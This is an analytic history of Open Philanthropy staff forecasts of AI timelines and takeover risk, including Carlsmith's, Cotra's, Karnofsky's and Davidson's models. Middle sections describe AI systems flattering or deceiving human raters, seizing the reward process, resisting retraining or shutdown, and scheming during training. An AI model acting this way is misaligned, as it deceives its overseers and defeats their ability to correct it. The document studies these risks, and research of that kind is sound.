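| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | about 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about everything up to the point of release. They gave a 42% chance, twice his 21%, that companies would be able to build APS systems, would want to, and would find safe ones much harder to build than unsafe ones. But they expected people to contain the problem. If power-seeking AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage, they put the chance of humanity losing power altogether at 5%, compared with his 40%.

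The superforecasters' answers also bear on the multiple-stage objection, which the survey had explained to them. When asked for the overall probability, they gave a figure five times the product of their medians for the individual stages. Some of that gap may be an artefact, because multiplying medians doesn't reproduce any one person's view, but it goes in the direction the critics predicted. The higher figure is still far below the critics' own estimates.

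Carlsmith didn't move his estimates far towards theirs. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, he was unsure how much weight to give their record on shorter-term questions, and he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower numbers than his. He also thought the last premise was more a matter of ethics than of forecasting. Still, he said the exercise had made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view.

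### Cotra's default path to takeover

Carlsmith asked how likely a catastrophe was, all things considered. In July 2022 Cotra asked the narrower question of what would happen if companies kept going in the most obvious direction (*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, Cotra 2022). She thought the world could plausibly develop transformative AI within 15 to 30 years. The simplest route she could see was to train one large neural network on many different difficult tasks while people rated its work, which she called human feedback on diverse tasks.

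The argument depends on three assumptions. The first is that companies race to train the most powerful models they can, without stopping before those models could defeat humanity. The second is that the training method keeps working as models grow and eventually produces one that can do scientific research by itself. The third is that companies make only an ordinary effort at safety, correcting bad behaviour they notice in everyday use but doing little specifically to prevent a takeover.

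Raters can only reward work that looks good to them. Honest and useful work will usually look best, but raters have some mistaken beliefs, and there are things they would rather not hear. In those cases, a model that tells them what they want to hear gets a higher rating than one that tells them the truth. A model good enough to do research would also know a lot about people and about its own training, including what raters can check. Training would then favour a model that works out what will earn a high rating, which Cotra called "playing the training game", over one that is always honest. Punishing the lies that raters catch doesn't clearly help, since it rewards both honesty and better concealment.

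Cotra expected a model of this kind to behave well for as long as people could detect and correct bad behaviour. She expected that to change once a company set many copies to work on research that moved too fast for people to follow. If training had made high ratings the model's goal, it could secure them more reliably by seizing control of the system that issues them. Karnofsky had imagined something similar in 2016, a program that tampers with its reward sensor. If the model had learned some other goal, it would still have a reason to stop people from retraining it or shutting it down.

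Cotra's claim that a model would overthrow its raters is more doubtful than her claim that it would flatter them. Training on human ratings clearly rewards a model, to some extent, for pleasing raters instead of informing them. It is less clear that the model would develop a goal that extends beyond its tasks and persists after release, rather than a loose set of mostly honest habits. In 2022 Cotra had to argue this from how training works, because no model came close to the abilities she described.

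Cotra concluded that takeover is more likely than not on this path "without specific countermeasures". Developers might take such measures, for example by using other AI systems to help raters check work, learning to read a model's reasoning from its internal workings, or deliberately searching for situations in which it misbehaves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of takeover is 60% without these measures and 10% with them, and that there is a 70% chance companies take them. The overall probability is then 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10%, or 25%, so someone could accept Cotra's argument completely and still think that humanity will probably keep control.

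### Karnofsky's ten to ninety percent

Later that year, Karnofsky gave a plainer version of her argument, with the same condition, in his blog post *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* He then compared the difficulties with the reasons for hope, and in late 2022 he wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of AI takeover under 10% or over 90%. He did not think anyone yet had much sense of how the two balanced.

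Karnofsky's range described which estimates the evidence of 2022 could support, so it would be a mistake to take the midpoint and report that he believed the risk was 50%. Estimates of 15% and 80% differ sharply about the danger, yet both are consistent with his statement. He ruled out only confident claims that takeover was nearly certain or nearly impossible, and he would have been wrong if there had been a strong argument for either at the time. As with forecasts of dates, the eventual outcome can't settle whether he was right.

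Elsewhere on Cold Takes, Karnofsky wrote that the risk depends on how far safety research has advanced by the time the systems arrive and how seriously people take the problem. He therefore found it unsurprising that estimates ran from about 1% to about 99%. A funder deciding how much to spend needs a narrower range. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* reports that he gave a figure of 50%, but on "a somewhat related question".

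### Which of these figures are comparable

The figures differ in the event they describe, the date by which it must happen and what they take for granted.

| Estimate | Event | Deadline | Assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021: about 5% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | Nothing |
| Carlsmith, 2022: over 10% | The same | 2070 | Nothing |
| Superforecasters: 1% | The same | 2070 | Nothing |
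| Carlsmith, 2021: about 8% (implied) | The same | 2070 | APS systems are feasible by 2070 |
| Superforecasters: 6% | Existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI | 2200 | AGI by 2070 |
| Cotra, 2022: more likely than not | AI takeover | None | Racing, human feedback, no specific countermeasures |
| Karnofsky, 2022: 10% to 90% | AI takeover | None | Transformative AI arrives (implied) |

Only the three estimates at the top, and those of reviewers who gave their own probabilities for Carlsmith's premises, are for the same question, so they can be compared directly. Carlsmith more than doubled his estimate in a year, and the superforecasters' estimate was a fifth of his original one.

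The superforecasters' equivalent of Carlsmith's implied 8% is a little over 1%, which is their 1% risk estimate divided by the 80% chance they gave APS systems by 2070. Their 6% isn't comparable because it allows another 130 years and assumes AGI, to which they gave only a 40% chance by 2070. Cotra's conclusion is compatible with Carlsmith's 5%, because he counted worlds that she set aside, in which the technology never arrives or developers make it safe.

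Karnofsky's range is best compared with estimates that also assume the technology exists. Carlsmith's implied 8% is just below the range. His revised figure is within it, at more than 15% if his timeline is unchanged.

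## 2022-2023: the dates move closer

In a post on 2 August 2022, Cotra wrote that her median date for transformative AI had moved from about 2050 to about 2040 in two years. Her separate argument about AI takeover, from July 2022, does not depend on when transformative AI arrives.

| Transformative AI by | Cotra's view, 2020 | Cotra's view, August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 15% |
| 2036 | 15% | 35% |
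| 2040 | about 25% | 50% |
| 2050 | 50% | 60% |

The older figures for 2036 and 2050 are as she recalled them in 2022. The older figure for 2030 comes from her model, and the one for 2040 is interpolated from the model's yearly probabilities.

Cotra included 2036 so that readers could compare her view with Karnofsky's 2016 claim. Her probability that transformative AI would arrive by then rose from 15% to 35%. She measured the change in odds, which roughly tripled, from 15:85 to 35:65. To justify that change, what she had observed or worked out since 2020 would have to be about three times as likely if it arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. Her odds for arrival by 2050 rose by only half, so her view changed more on how early it might come than on whether it would come by mid-century.

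Cotra warned that the new numbers were rough and likely to move again, and commenters on the post pointed out apparent inconsistencies. She gave about 10% by 2026, then added only five percentage points over the four years to 2030 and twenty over the following six. The yearly chance also fell from almost 4% in the late 2030s to 1% in the 2040s. In a reply that is evidently hers, Cotra defended the drop in the 2040s. She argued that spending on training was rising fast from a low base and each year's increase brought new chances of success, but that by the 2040s or 2050s companies would find it much harder to keep raising their budgets. A critic agreed that spending must slow at some point, but noted that her numbers require the slowdown to come right around 2040. The critic argued that someone unsure of the year should spread the slowdown over a range of dates, which gives a smoother curve.

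### Why Cotra changed her mind

The first reason she listed was that she now required less of the AI. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough for AI to automate most machine-learning research and engineering, because this would greatly speed up AI research and soon produce the more capable model. In her example, human researchers need ten years from some starting point to build an AI scientist. If AI developers were available at that point and made the field ten times as fast, it would take one year.

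This makes the two medians harder to compare, since part of the ten-year difference comes from forecasting an easier achievement. But in the example the AI scientist also arrives nine years earlier, so the change in definition doesn't explain the whole difference.

Her second reason, which followed from the lower bar, was that she no longer thought the first transformative models would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. That need had been her main argument for training on long tasks, and she had seen little evidence since 2020 that such training was getting cheaper. A model that writes code for AI research can learn from public code, companies' internal code and even records of engineers' keystrokes. Most of the reasoning behind a program is also visible in its code, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimenting that went into it.

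She also gave explicit weight to the possibility that scaling up language models to roughly the size of a brain would be enough on its own. In her original anchor for short tasks, she had assumed that a model would get feedback about every 32 seconds of subjective time on average, whereas a language model gets it about every second.

These changes matter a lot in her framework because the 2020 report's median requirement for short tasks was about 3,000 times lower than for medium ones. At the rates in that report, a difference that large shifts the forecast by more than ten years. She moved only part of the weight, so her median shifted less.

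Her remaining reasons for earlier dates were these:

- Her model had extended past trends in hardware, algorithms and spending. She now expected profitable AI products to attract more investment than the trends implied, and early systems to do some of the research themselves.
- Deep learning had kept improving with scale. She had already given this an 80% chance of working, so two more years without a wall raised her confidence only modestly.
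- Models had improved on some benchmarks notably faster than forecasters predicted. She was unsure how much this should count.
- She had underestimated by nearly ten times how much computation a dollar bought in 2020.

The last item is a correction and isn't evidence about AI's abilities, but in her model, making computation ten times cheaper moves the date three or four years earlier.

DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" result gave a reason to move the dates later. It indicated that the best amount of training data grows in proportion to a model's size, so a model ten times as large seemed to need ten times as much data, where Cotra had assumed about six. This delays her forecast because her method takes the model's size from the brain, so only the data requirement can change. Several readers found it strange that a discovery about training models more efficiently should delay anything. A forecaster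 who started from a target level of performance would move the dates earlier, since the result shows how to reach that level with less compute. The direction of the update therefore depends on whether brain size is the right place to start, which was the main thing Cotra's critics disputed in 2021.

She was also somewhat surprised that companies had not done more with language models. She took this as a sign that either the models were less impressive than they seemed or turning them into economic value was harder than she had believed. When a reader asked what she had expected, she named assistants that write emails or do simple shopping, and coding tools that excited people more than Codex, OpenAI's programming model. One commenter suggested that large companies were holding back for fear of embarrassment. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four months later, and the lack of popular products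 soon stopped being a reason to expect later dates.

The most serious objection in the comments concerned her lower bar, which works only if human labour is what limits AI research. A commenter pointed out that on two of the benchmarks with surprising progress, the record-setting results came from fairly simple methods and a great deal of computation. If researchers spend much of their time waiting for computers, replacing the researchers with fast software won't make the field ten times as fast. Cotra expected coding models to automate the work step by step, though perhaps rapidly, rather than in a sudden jump when someone found a "deep core of intelligence". But she did not estimate in the post how much a shortage of computation would slow the process.

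Cotra openly described pressures that could bias her judgement in either direction. A large revision would make her earlier work look worse, which gave her a motive to revise too little. But most of her friends believed in short timelines, and short timelines would make her career look better justified. For two years, people had kept telling her that her dates were too late, and hardly ever that they were too early. She admitted to being less curious than she should be about economists and machine-learning researchers who would have called them too early. She had also spent far more time picturing worlds in which AI moves fast than worlds in which it moves slowly.

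She expected the new dates to change how she talked about AI more than what she decided. She planned to be "more forceful and less sheepish" about urgency when recruiting people. In theory, an earlier date should also move money towards AI and away from areas such as pandemic prevention, but she wrote that it made no difference because Open Philanthropy already wanted to spend more on AI and was short of people to find and assess grants.

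### From a fifth of cognitive work to all of it

One of Cotra's reasons was that AI would speed up its own development, an idea she credited her colleague Tom Davidson with working out in detail. Davidson (2023) built a new model around it in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He mainly asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate 100%.

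Davidson weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they prioritised it. There must also be enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does the task. Workers earn about half of the world's roughly $100 trillion in annual output, so AI that reached the 20% mark could add roughly $10 trillion a year if people used it wherever it was profitable. Davidson admitted that 20% was a fairly arbitrary starting point. A few isolated successes such as automated driving might be enough to reach 5%, and AI might already be transforming the world by 50%. He thought that AI at 100% would very likely be able to disempower humanity permanently if it tried.

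The model measures progress in effective compute, which allows for better algorithms as well as more hardware:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Effective compute adjusts for algorithmic efficiency, so each FLOP counts double if algorithms become twice as efficient. Davidson's best guess was that training AI able to do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI able to do 20% of them, though he found anything from ten times to a hundred million times plausible. He called this ratio the effective FLOP gap. The time between the two levels of AI is roughly the size of the gap divided by the speed at which developers cross it.

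Progress accelerates as AI contributes to it. When AI can do a fifth of cognitive work, it can help design chips and write better training algorithms. It also makes the economy larger, which provides more money for training. The next generation of AI systems therefore has more effective compute than human effort alone would have provided, and can do a larger share of tasks, including research. That speeds up the following generation even more. The model accounts for the work AI still can't do, which slows the process, but the share of such work keeps shrinking.

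Some invented numbers show how strong this effect can be. Suppose that people working alone take three years to multiply effective compute by ten. Crossing a 10,000-fold gap takes four such steps, or twelve years. If AI doubles the speed of research after each step, the steps take 3 years, 18 months, 9 months and about 4½ months, or a little over 5½ years in total. The first step, when AI contributes least, takes more than half of that time.

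Davidson's own calculations follow the same pattern.

| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple estimate, human effort only | 8 |
| Full model, human effort only | 12 |
| Full model, with AI contributing | 5 |
| Median of simulations over many possible inputs | 3 |

The full model without AI is slower than the simple estimate because it includes bottlenecks the simple one leaves out. The simulations are faster than the best-guess run for two reasons. If AGI turns out to be relatively easy to train, the gap can't be very large, so averaging over the possibilities shrinks it. Some of the simulations also assume that AI research is much easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

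The median simulation took three years, but a tenth took less than about ten months and another tenth took more than twelve years. Davidson's personal estimate had the same median but a wider spread, from about four months to twenty years, because he wanted to allow for sudden breakthroughs and for delays that the model leaves out. He guessed that superintelligence would follow AGI in less than a year. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, notes that people had been calling this sort of gradual progress a "slow takeoff", a misleading name for a transition that takes three years.

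### Why the loop brings the date forward

The median date for full automation in Davidson's model was 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 date in Biological anchors. Davidson kept Cotra's distribution for how much computation the training would require, so the difference doesn't come from a new belief about how hard it is to build a transformative system.

In the worked example for the medium-task anchor in Cotra's report, a developer in 2035 can afford only about one part in 4,500 of the computation required, and closing the gap at a steady rate takes until 2047. Davidson's best guess is that a developer within a factor of 10,000 of the requirement already has AI that can do more than a fifth of cognitive work. In Cotra's model, this AI does nothing to speed up research, so hardware and algorithms keep improving at the old pace. If it instead helps with the research and cuts the remaining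 twelve years to five or six, the date moves from 2047 to about 2040.

The loop can only shorten the last part of the timeline, because AI has to be useful before it can help. It doesn't bring forward the date when AI first does 20% of cognitive work. This makes early warning less reliable, because someone who sees AI reach that level and extends the previous decade's trend will expect far more time than the model's forecast.

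Davidson gave two other reasons for the earlier date. He allowed developers to spend more on the largest training run than Cotra had, and he took into account that people might reach full automation sooner by using huge amounts of computation to run a somewhat weaker AI. He did not say how many of the ten years came from each of the three causes, so it would be wrong to attribute them all to the loop.

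He also stated his assumptions clearly. One, which Yudkowsky had attacked in Cotra's report, was that better algorithms only reduce the amount of computation needed. The model leaves out shortages of data and training environments, and most delays between developing AI and using it. It contains no estimate of risk because it can't predict whether an AI will deceive people or try to take power. A three-year transition gives people less time to notice and correct problems than a twelve-year one, which is a reason to worry more, but how much more depends on arguments like Carlsmith's and Cotra's about what such systems would do.

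People have since disagreed about why Cotra's 2020 forecast was too slow. A safety researcher who replied to Yudkowsky's 2025 post blamed mainly the missing feedback loop, and credited Open Philanthropy with finding the fault itself through Davidson's report. Astral Codex Ten blames ordinary algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson were fairly close on spending and the price of computation, but they expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, training becomes about 3.7 times as efficient at the rate they expected and 243 times as efficient at the true rate.

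Cotra wrote in 2020 that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of her model. The best study she had found suggested that efficiency doubled every 16 months, but she deliberately assumed slower progress, reasoning that researchers improve fastest on narrow tasks with clear scores. A reader of her 2022 update asked whether she still assumed this, since newer data pointed to a doubling every year. If the blog's figure is right, much of the error existed before AI did any research, and the loop partly made up for an assumed rate of progress that was too low.

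### Whether ChatGPT caused the change

Davidson released his draft about two months after ChatGPT came out, and Open Philanthropy posted the report on its website in June 2023. An outsider looking only at these dates could suspect that the organisation became willing to discuss a fast transition only after the public stopped finding the idea strange.

An engineer who had been heavily involved in the project denied this in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post. The engineer said that the basic model and argument existed by December 2021 at the latest, in a spreadsheet Davidson had built. Davidson spent the following year adding features, answering feedback and checking how far the results depended on the inputs, and the report was close to its final form well before ChatGPT came out. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* confirms that outside engineers coded the model and ran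 the simulations, which would have been hard to start and finish in two months. The safety researcher also argued that a large organisation would struggle to react to ChatGPT that quickly, because Open Philanthropy's leaders would have had to notice the change in mood, alter their strategy, tell the staff, and get a long technical report polished and approved.

The engineer was recalling events from four years earlier and defending work they had contributed to. Cotra's update is better evidence because it was written at the time, in August 2022. In it, she thanked Davidson for his research on how spending and automation feed back into progress, and she had already shortened her own timeline partly because of that research.

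ChatGPT therefore can't have caused the earlier dates in either piece of work. It may still have affected how many people read the work, how confidently staff repeated the dates in public, or how much weight senior people gave them when deciding what to fund. The December 2021 spreadsheet isn't evidence about any of these effects. It does show that in the same month Karnofsky was defending biological anchors against Yudkowsky, a colleague had a working model that implied the biological anchors dates were too late.

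### Karnofsky on what to do if it came very soon

Karnofsky treated short timelines as a planning problem in a 2022 post, "How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?", where he imagined an AI company that believes it can develop transformative AI within a year. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, he went through the strategies the company could use to align such a system and why each might or might not work.

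In another post that year, he set out three broad hopes. Researchers might learn to read an AI's aims from its internal workings, which he called "digital neuroscience". Developers might keep AI systems safe by limiting what the systems can do. They might also use some AI systems to criticise and supervise others. In 2023 he published hypothetical stories about how rapid development of transformative AI could lead to catastrophe.

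"Very soon" in the title is an assumption of the exercise, not a forecast. A comment on Yudkowsky's post, evidently by Karnofsky, describes his view as of November 2021. He could sympathise with someone who gave transformative AI a 40% or 50% chance of arriving by 2036, but he did not think arrival by then "a good default expectation". A chance somewhere between 10% and 50% had seemed to him enough to justify urgent action. A funder with that view has good reason to plan for the worst case, particularly as a plan for a one-year warning is of little use if people start making it only when the year begins.

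Davidson's result makes Karnofsky's exercise useful for longer timelines too. If AI goes from doing a fifth of cognitive work to all of it in about three years, a developer will face something like Karnofsky's scenario whether those years come in 2026 or 2046. In her update, Cotra had begun to consider a related possibility, that researchers could make very fast progress on alignment with the help of fairly limited AI in the last months or year before systems became capable of taking over. She wasn't sure how realistic this was.

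In 2023 Karnofsky took leave from Open Philanthropy to work on AI safety directly. This fits with a growing sense of urgency, but we can't infer a forecast date from it, and he could have made the same choice even if his forecast had not changed since 2021.

His colleagues also wrote more about the danger of AI that year, without making claims about timing. Cotra started a blog for general readers, *Planned Obsolescence*, with the journalist Kelsey Piper. One of its arguments is that even perfect alignment would not be enough to make AI good for the world, because it would only stop systems from deliberately going against their designers' wishes. Carlsmith published a long report on "scheming", in which an AI pretends to be aligned during training so that it can gain power later. He called scheming a "disturbingly plausible outcome".

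### The AI Worldviews Contest

In 2023 Open Philanthropy also ran a contest that paid outsiders for essays challenging its views on AI. The questions were how likely AGI was by 2043, and how likely an existential catastrophe was if AGI arrived by 2070. The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had announced a similar prize in September 2022, two months before FTX collapsed.

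The two questions treat timing and danger separately. The year in the first happens to be the median from Davidson's model, so anyone who took that model at face value would have answered about 50%. The second assumes that the technology exists, so it corresponds more closely to the 8% implied by Carlsmith's first estimate than to his headline figure of 5%.

Yudkowsky later cited the contest as evidence that Open Philanthropy welcomed only disagreement it was already comfortable with. He wrote that Open Philanthropy gave all the prize money to essays arguing for longer timelines and lower risk, and that reality turned out to lie in the opposite direction. He thought the awards were predictable because a bureaucracy likes to look daring while rewarding critics who tell it to be less extreme.

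The charge makes two claims, one about who won and one about why. Yudkowsky names no winning essay and quotes no judge in his comment, so the claim about who won rests on his word. A commenter who replied did not dispute that claim but gave a more mundane account of the contest. The commenter said Open Philanthropy would never have held it if FTX had not started the idea and then collapsed, and had the impression that the entries had not excited the staff.

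Even if Yudkowsky is right about every prize, inferring a bias would require knowing how many good essays argued for earlier dates or higher risk, because the judges could only reward what was submitted. People who already agreed with Yudkowsky may have had little wish to enter, since he had given up on persuading the organisation by then. A contest meant to challenge Open Philanthropy's views would also attract people who thought the organisation worried too much, since most outsiders thought so by 2023.

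The stronger version of the charge, that Open Philanthropy tolerated only reassuring disagreement, is hard to reconcile with its own staff's work. Between 2021 and 2023 it employed Davidson to build a model that brought the date ten years closer, sought comments on the model from people including Yudkowsky and Soares, and published it. But employing a researcher is different from awarding a prize, and judges may well be more comfortable giving public awards to sceptics than to people who are more alarmed than they are.

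Yudkowsky's remark that reality went the other way is partly premature, because the first question doesn't resolve until 2043 and no one can yet answer the second. His better evidence is that the staff themselves later moved towards earlier dates. That shift counts against the conclusions of the essays that argued for later dates, at least in the staff's own view, but it doesn't show that the judges chose those essays for their conclusions.

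## 2024-2026: urgency becomes the public message

In its October 2024 introduction to a reading list of its staff's work, Open Philanthropy wrote that recent advances had led "many experts" to predict that transformative AI might arrive earlier than previously thought. It didn't say whether its own staff agreed. It asked whether transformative AI might be ten years away or a hundred, and referred readers to staff reports, the newest from 2023. By September 2026 the organisation had become Coefficient Giving. Its president, Emily Oehlsen, wrote in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that transformative AI might come within the next few years and that her own timelines had shortened.

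Open Philanthropy had also become less precise about what it meant by transformative AI. Its 2024 introduction described systems that "could match or surpass human intelligence" and dramatically alter the course of civilisation. In 2016 Karnofsky had wanted to include systems that lacked many human abilities, as long as their effects were large enough. Taken literally, the 2024 description is stricter and closer to AGI, so systems that meet it should arrive later. It was probably a convenient phrase for general readers, but neither Oehlsen nor the chief executive, Alexander Berger, gave a precise definition in 2026.

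### What the leaders wrote in 2026

Berger had spent most of his career at Open Philanthropy on global health and American policy, and had at first doubted that work on AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. In March 2026, he wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* that people with short AGI timelines had made much more accurate predictions than he had. In each of the last few years, he had accepted that progress might not slow down, while "on some level" expecting that it would. Now he increasingly saw fast progress as the default.

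Berger cited several kinds of evidence. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, and the growth in that length seemed to be speeding up. An index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks showed no sign of slowing. AI systems were doing large parts of some engineering projects, including a compiler, and were reaching benchmark scores sooner than most superforecasters or specialists had predicted. In a footnote, Berger warned that extrapolating from recent growth can also drive financial bubbles. He didn't say what his own predictions had been, so readers can't tell how far off they were.

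Two months later Coefficient Giving published a letter that George Rosenfeld, its deputy director for global catastrophic risks, had written to his family and friends. *A Personal Letter from George Rosenfeld on Transformative AI* (2026) explains why he thinks AI may be only years away from causing enormous change, and why he is uneasy about how it is being developed. The letter is one person's view, but the organisation chose to share it with people new to the subject, saying that more people should be having such conversations. In 2020, by contrast, Cotra had asked readers not to circulate the main graphics from her draft widely.

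Oehlsen gave four reasons for her shorter timelines:

- AI capabilities had progressed rapidly.
- Agentic coding had become common, meaning that AI systems write and test software over many steps with little supervision.
- Revenue at the leading AI companies had grown at an unprecedented rate.
- She used AI every day in her own work.

The first two overlap, since coding is one of the capabilities that improved. Readers also can't examine her daily experience. Revenue is more independent evidence. In 2022 Cotra had treated the lack of commercial products as a modest reason to expect later dates, and that reason no longer applied.

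Cotra's forecasts for 2025 also suggest that forecasters could learn something from revenue that they couldn't learn from benchmarks. In December 2024 she overestimated the next year's progress on almost every benchmark, but underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. She expected it to reach about $17 billion by December 2025, and it reached about $30.5 billion. She suspected that the survey had given her too low a starting figure, which would explain part of the miss. Someone who shared her expectations and watched only benchmarks would have had reason to lengthen their timeline slightly that year.

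Oehlsen said she was uncertain about her projections. She thought people who had taken short timelines seriously were "looking increasingly correct", but she gave no probability. Her claim that transformative AI "may" arrive within a few years is consistent with either a 15% or a 60% chance of it arriving by 2030.

Cotra, Davidson and Carlsmith, who had produced most of the organisation's estimates, all left in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving. Berger wrote that rebuilding an AI research team was a possible priority for 2026, but he mainly wanted researchers who could turn other organisations' work into plans for grants. The leaders' public statements became more urgent but contained fewer claims that outsiders could test.

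### Dates from Cotra and Karnofsky

Early in 2025, while still at Open Philanthropy, Cotra said her timeline was about a year later than safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's at the 25% mark and one or two years later at the median. Her estimates were therefore a 25% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032.

The model in her 2020 report gave transformative AI about a 5% chance by 2028 and 9% to 11% by 2031 or 2032, so the probabilities had risen roughly fivefold. The comparison is inexact. The new dates are for a substantially weaker milestone, which makes her change of mind look larger than it was. But the 2020 model forecast when training would be affordable, not when a working system would exist, which makes the change look smaller.

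One participant in a later discussion thought his median for transformative AI would be about two years later than his median for the weaker milestone. Adding the same amount to Cotra's median would put it at 2033 or 2034, still six or seven years before the 2040 she gave in 2022.

In a podcast interview with Wiblin in October 2025, shortly before she left for METR, Cotra said the world might be approaching an "intelligence explosion", a period when AI automates AI research. 80,000 Hours notes that she had led Open Philanthropy's grants for technical AI safety in 2024, so she had been choosing what to fund as well as making forecasts. Much of the interview was about how people could use AI systems during such a period to help solve its problems.

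Her next published numbers, from around the start of 2026, covered only the year ahead. She gave a 10% chance that AI research and development would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. She thought that, at the time, progress would practically stop if a company tried this. She gave a 5% chance to a more demanding milestone, an AI that achieves ambitious long-term goals better than the world's leading expert in any domain, at similar cost and speed. She thought it most likely that "nothing too crazy" would happen that year. A 10% chance in 2026 is consistent with a median in the early 2030s.

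Karnofsky gave his newest figure in a comment on Yudkowsky's post of 20 December 2025, writing that he was "now at >50% by 2036, indeed by 2031 or so". He offered it as an update to his 2021 Cold Takes forecasts for transformative AI. The comment is evidently his, since its writer describes those forecasts as his own.

His median was about 2060 in 2021, so it moved almost thirty years earlier in four years. In 2021 he could sympathise with a 40% or 50% chance by 2036, but he wrote, in the passage he quoted under Yudkowsky's post, that he would struggle to understand anyone who went higher. He now goes higher himself. Unexpected evidence can change a forecast, but the range of views he considered reasonable in 2021 was too narrow.

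Karnofsky wrote this after nearly a year at Anthropic. He has disclosed that his wife, Daniela Amodei, is the company's president and co-founder and owns equity in it, and that she has made a legally non-binding pledge to donate 80% of that equity. She also has equity in OpenAI, where she used to work. He accepts that the conflict of interest matters and doesn't claim his views are unaffected. He objects only to people inferring his opinion on particular questions from his marriage, which he says has led them to wrong conclusions more than once. Working at a leading AI company may give him better information about progress, but it also surrounds him with people who have a financial and professional stake in rapid progress.

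| Person and date | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, early 2025 | A milestone weaker than transformative AI | 25% by 2028, 50% by 2031–32 |
| Karnofsky, December 2025 | Transformative AI | Over 50% by about 2031 |
| Cotra, around the start of 2026 | Almost full automation of AI research and development | 10% by the end of 2026 |
| Berger, March 2026 | AGI | None |
| Oehlsen, September 2026 | Transformative AI | None, but possible "within the next few years" |

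### Estimates of the danger

As Karnofsky came to expect transformative AI decades sooner, he also ruled out more of the highest estimates of its danger. In 2022 he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. In his comment on Yudkowsky's post, he wrote that if he gave a similar range now, the top would be lower, "maybe something in the neighborhood of 50%?" He gave no new lower limit and no reason for the change. Neither the 2022 range nor the lower top is his own probability of takeover.

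His position at Anthropic matters more for his risk estimate than for his timeline, because the company builds the kind of system he is assessing and its employees have an obvious motive to believe they can manage the danger. Without his reasons, an outsider can't tell whether he was responding to progress in safety research, the behaviour of recent models or his colleagues' opinions.

Luke Muehlhauser, whose team recommends grants on AI governance and policy, stated a more pessimistic personal view in 2025. Responding to Yudkowsky's claim that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, he wrote that his own reasoning since 2010 had led him to a slightly weaker version: if anyone builds it under anything close to current conditions, probably everyone dies or is severely disempowered. He called this his "inside view". His overall view, which also drew on broader comparisons and partly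 deferred to others who had studied the question, was more agnostic, and he had not consistently considered that outcome probable.

"Probably" implies more than 50%, far above the 5% in Carlsmith's 2021 report, but Muehlhauser made two assumptions that Carlsmith didn't: that someone builds superintelligence and that conditions don't improve much. Muehlhauser's statement resembles Cotra's 2022 argument, which was also about what would happen without better precautions. It also suggests that at least one senior staff member had, by his own reasoning, been much more worried than a reader of the 2021 report would have guessed. But he was describing fifteen years of his opinions from memory, and his overall view was less alarming.

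Muehlhauser disagreed that people like him used milder language mainly to stay respectable. He attributed the difference to how confident anyone can reasonably be about poorly understood technologies in unprecedented circumstances. He thought people who held the stronger view should argue for it "loudly and repeatedly", because a lack of political will was the greatest obstacle to reducing the risk. But he expected public argument to have limited effect while the evidence was unclear and AI had automated so little of the economy. He thought most concrete progress came from dozens of people working for years, largely out of sight, on things like export controls and companies' safety policies.

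Cotra's forecasts for 2026 included a 0.5% chance that AI systems would escape human control so completely that even the American military couldn't destroy them or regain control. Most of that chance came from scenarios in which AI fully automated its own research by the middle of the year. She gave near-full automation a 10% chance, so the two figures imply a risk of at most about 5% over the rest of 2026 if it happened. Because these figures cover only 2026, they can't be compared directly with estimates that run to 2070.

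### Planning for a few years

Early in 2025 the organisation set a goal of being able to respond faster if timelines turned out to be short. Claire Zabel, a long-serving grantmaker, took charge of the work. In March 2026 she was still building a team and deciding which projects might be useful. Oehlsen later said the team began in 2025 and was working out what Coefficient Giving should do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years.

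Karnofsky recalled asking much the same question between 2016 and 2022, but a permanent group to plan for very short timelines was new. The group's existence doesn't imply that Coefficient Giving considers early arrival likely. Oehlsen presented it as an addition to other AI teams, which divide their work by subject and hedge across possible dates. Berger also described a diversified approach that supports work likely to be useful in many futures.

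Planning for transformative AI has spread beyond the staff who work on its risks. In 2026 Coefficient Giving invited proposals on global health and wellbeing "in an era of transformative AI", with $10 million to $30 million available. This suggests that its leaders wanted the rest of the organisation to take the possibility seriously, but they could fund such work without expecting transformative AI by any particular date.

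### From $168 million to over $1 billion

Oehlsen published these totals for the organisation's commitments:

| Year | Technical AI safety, security and field-building | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Over $150 million by September |

In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to its AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

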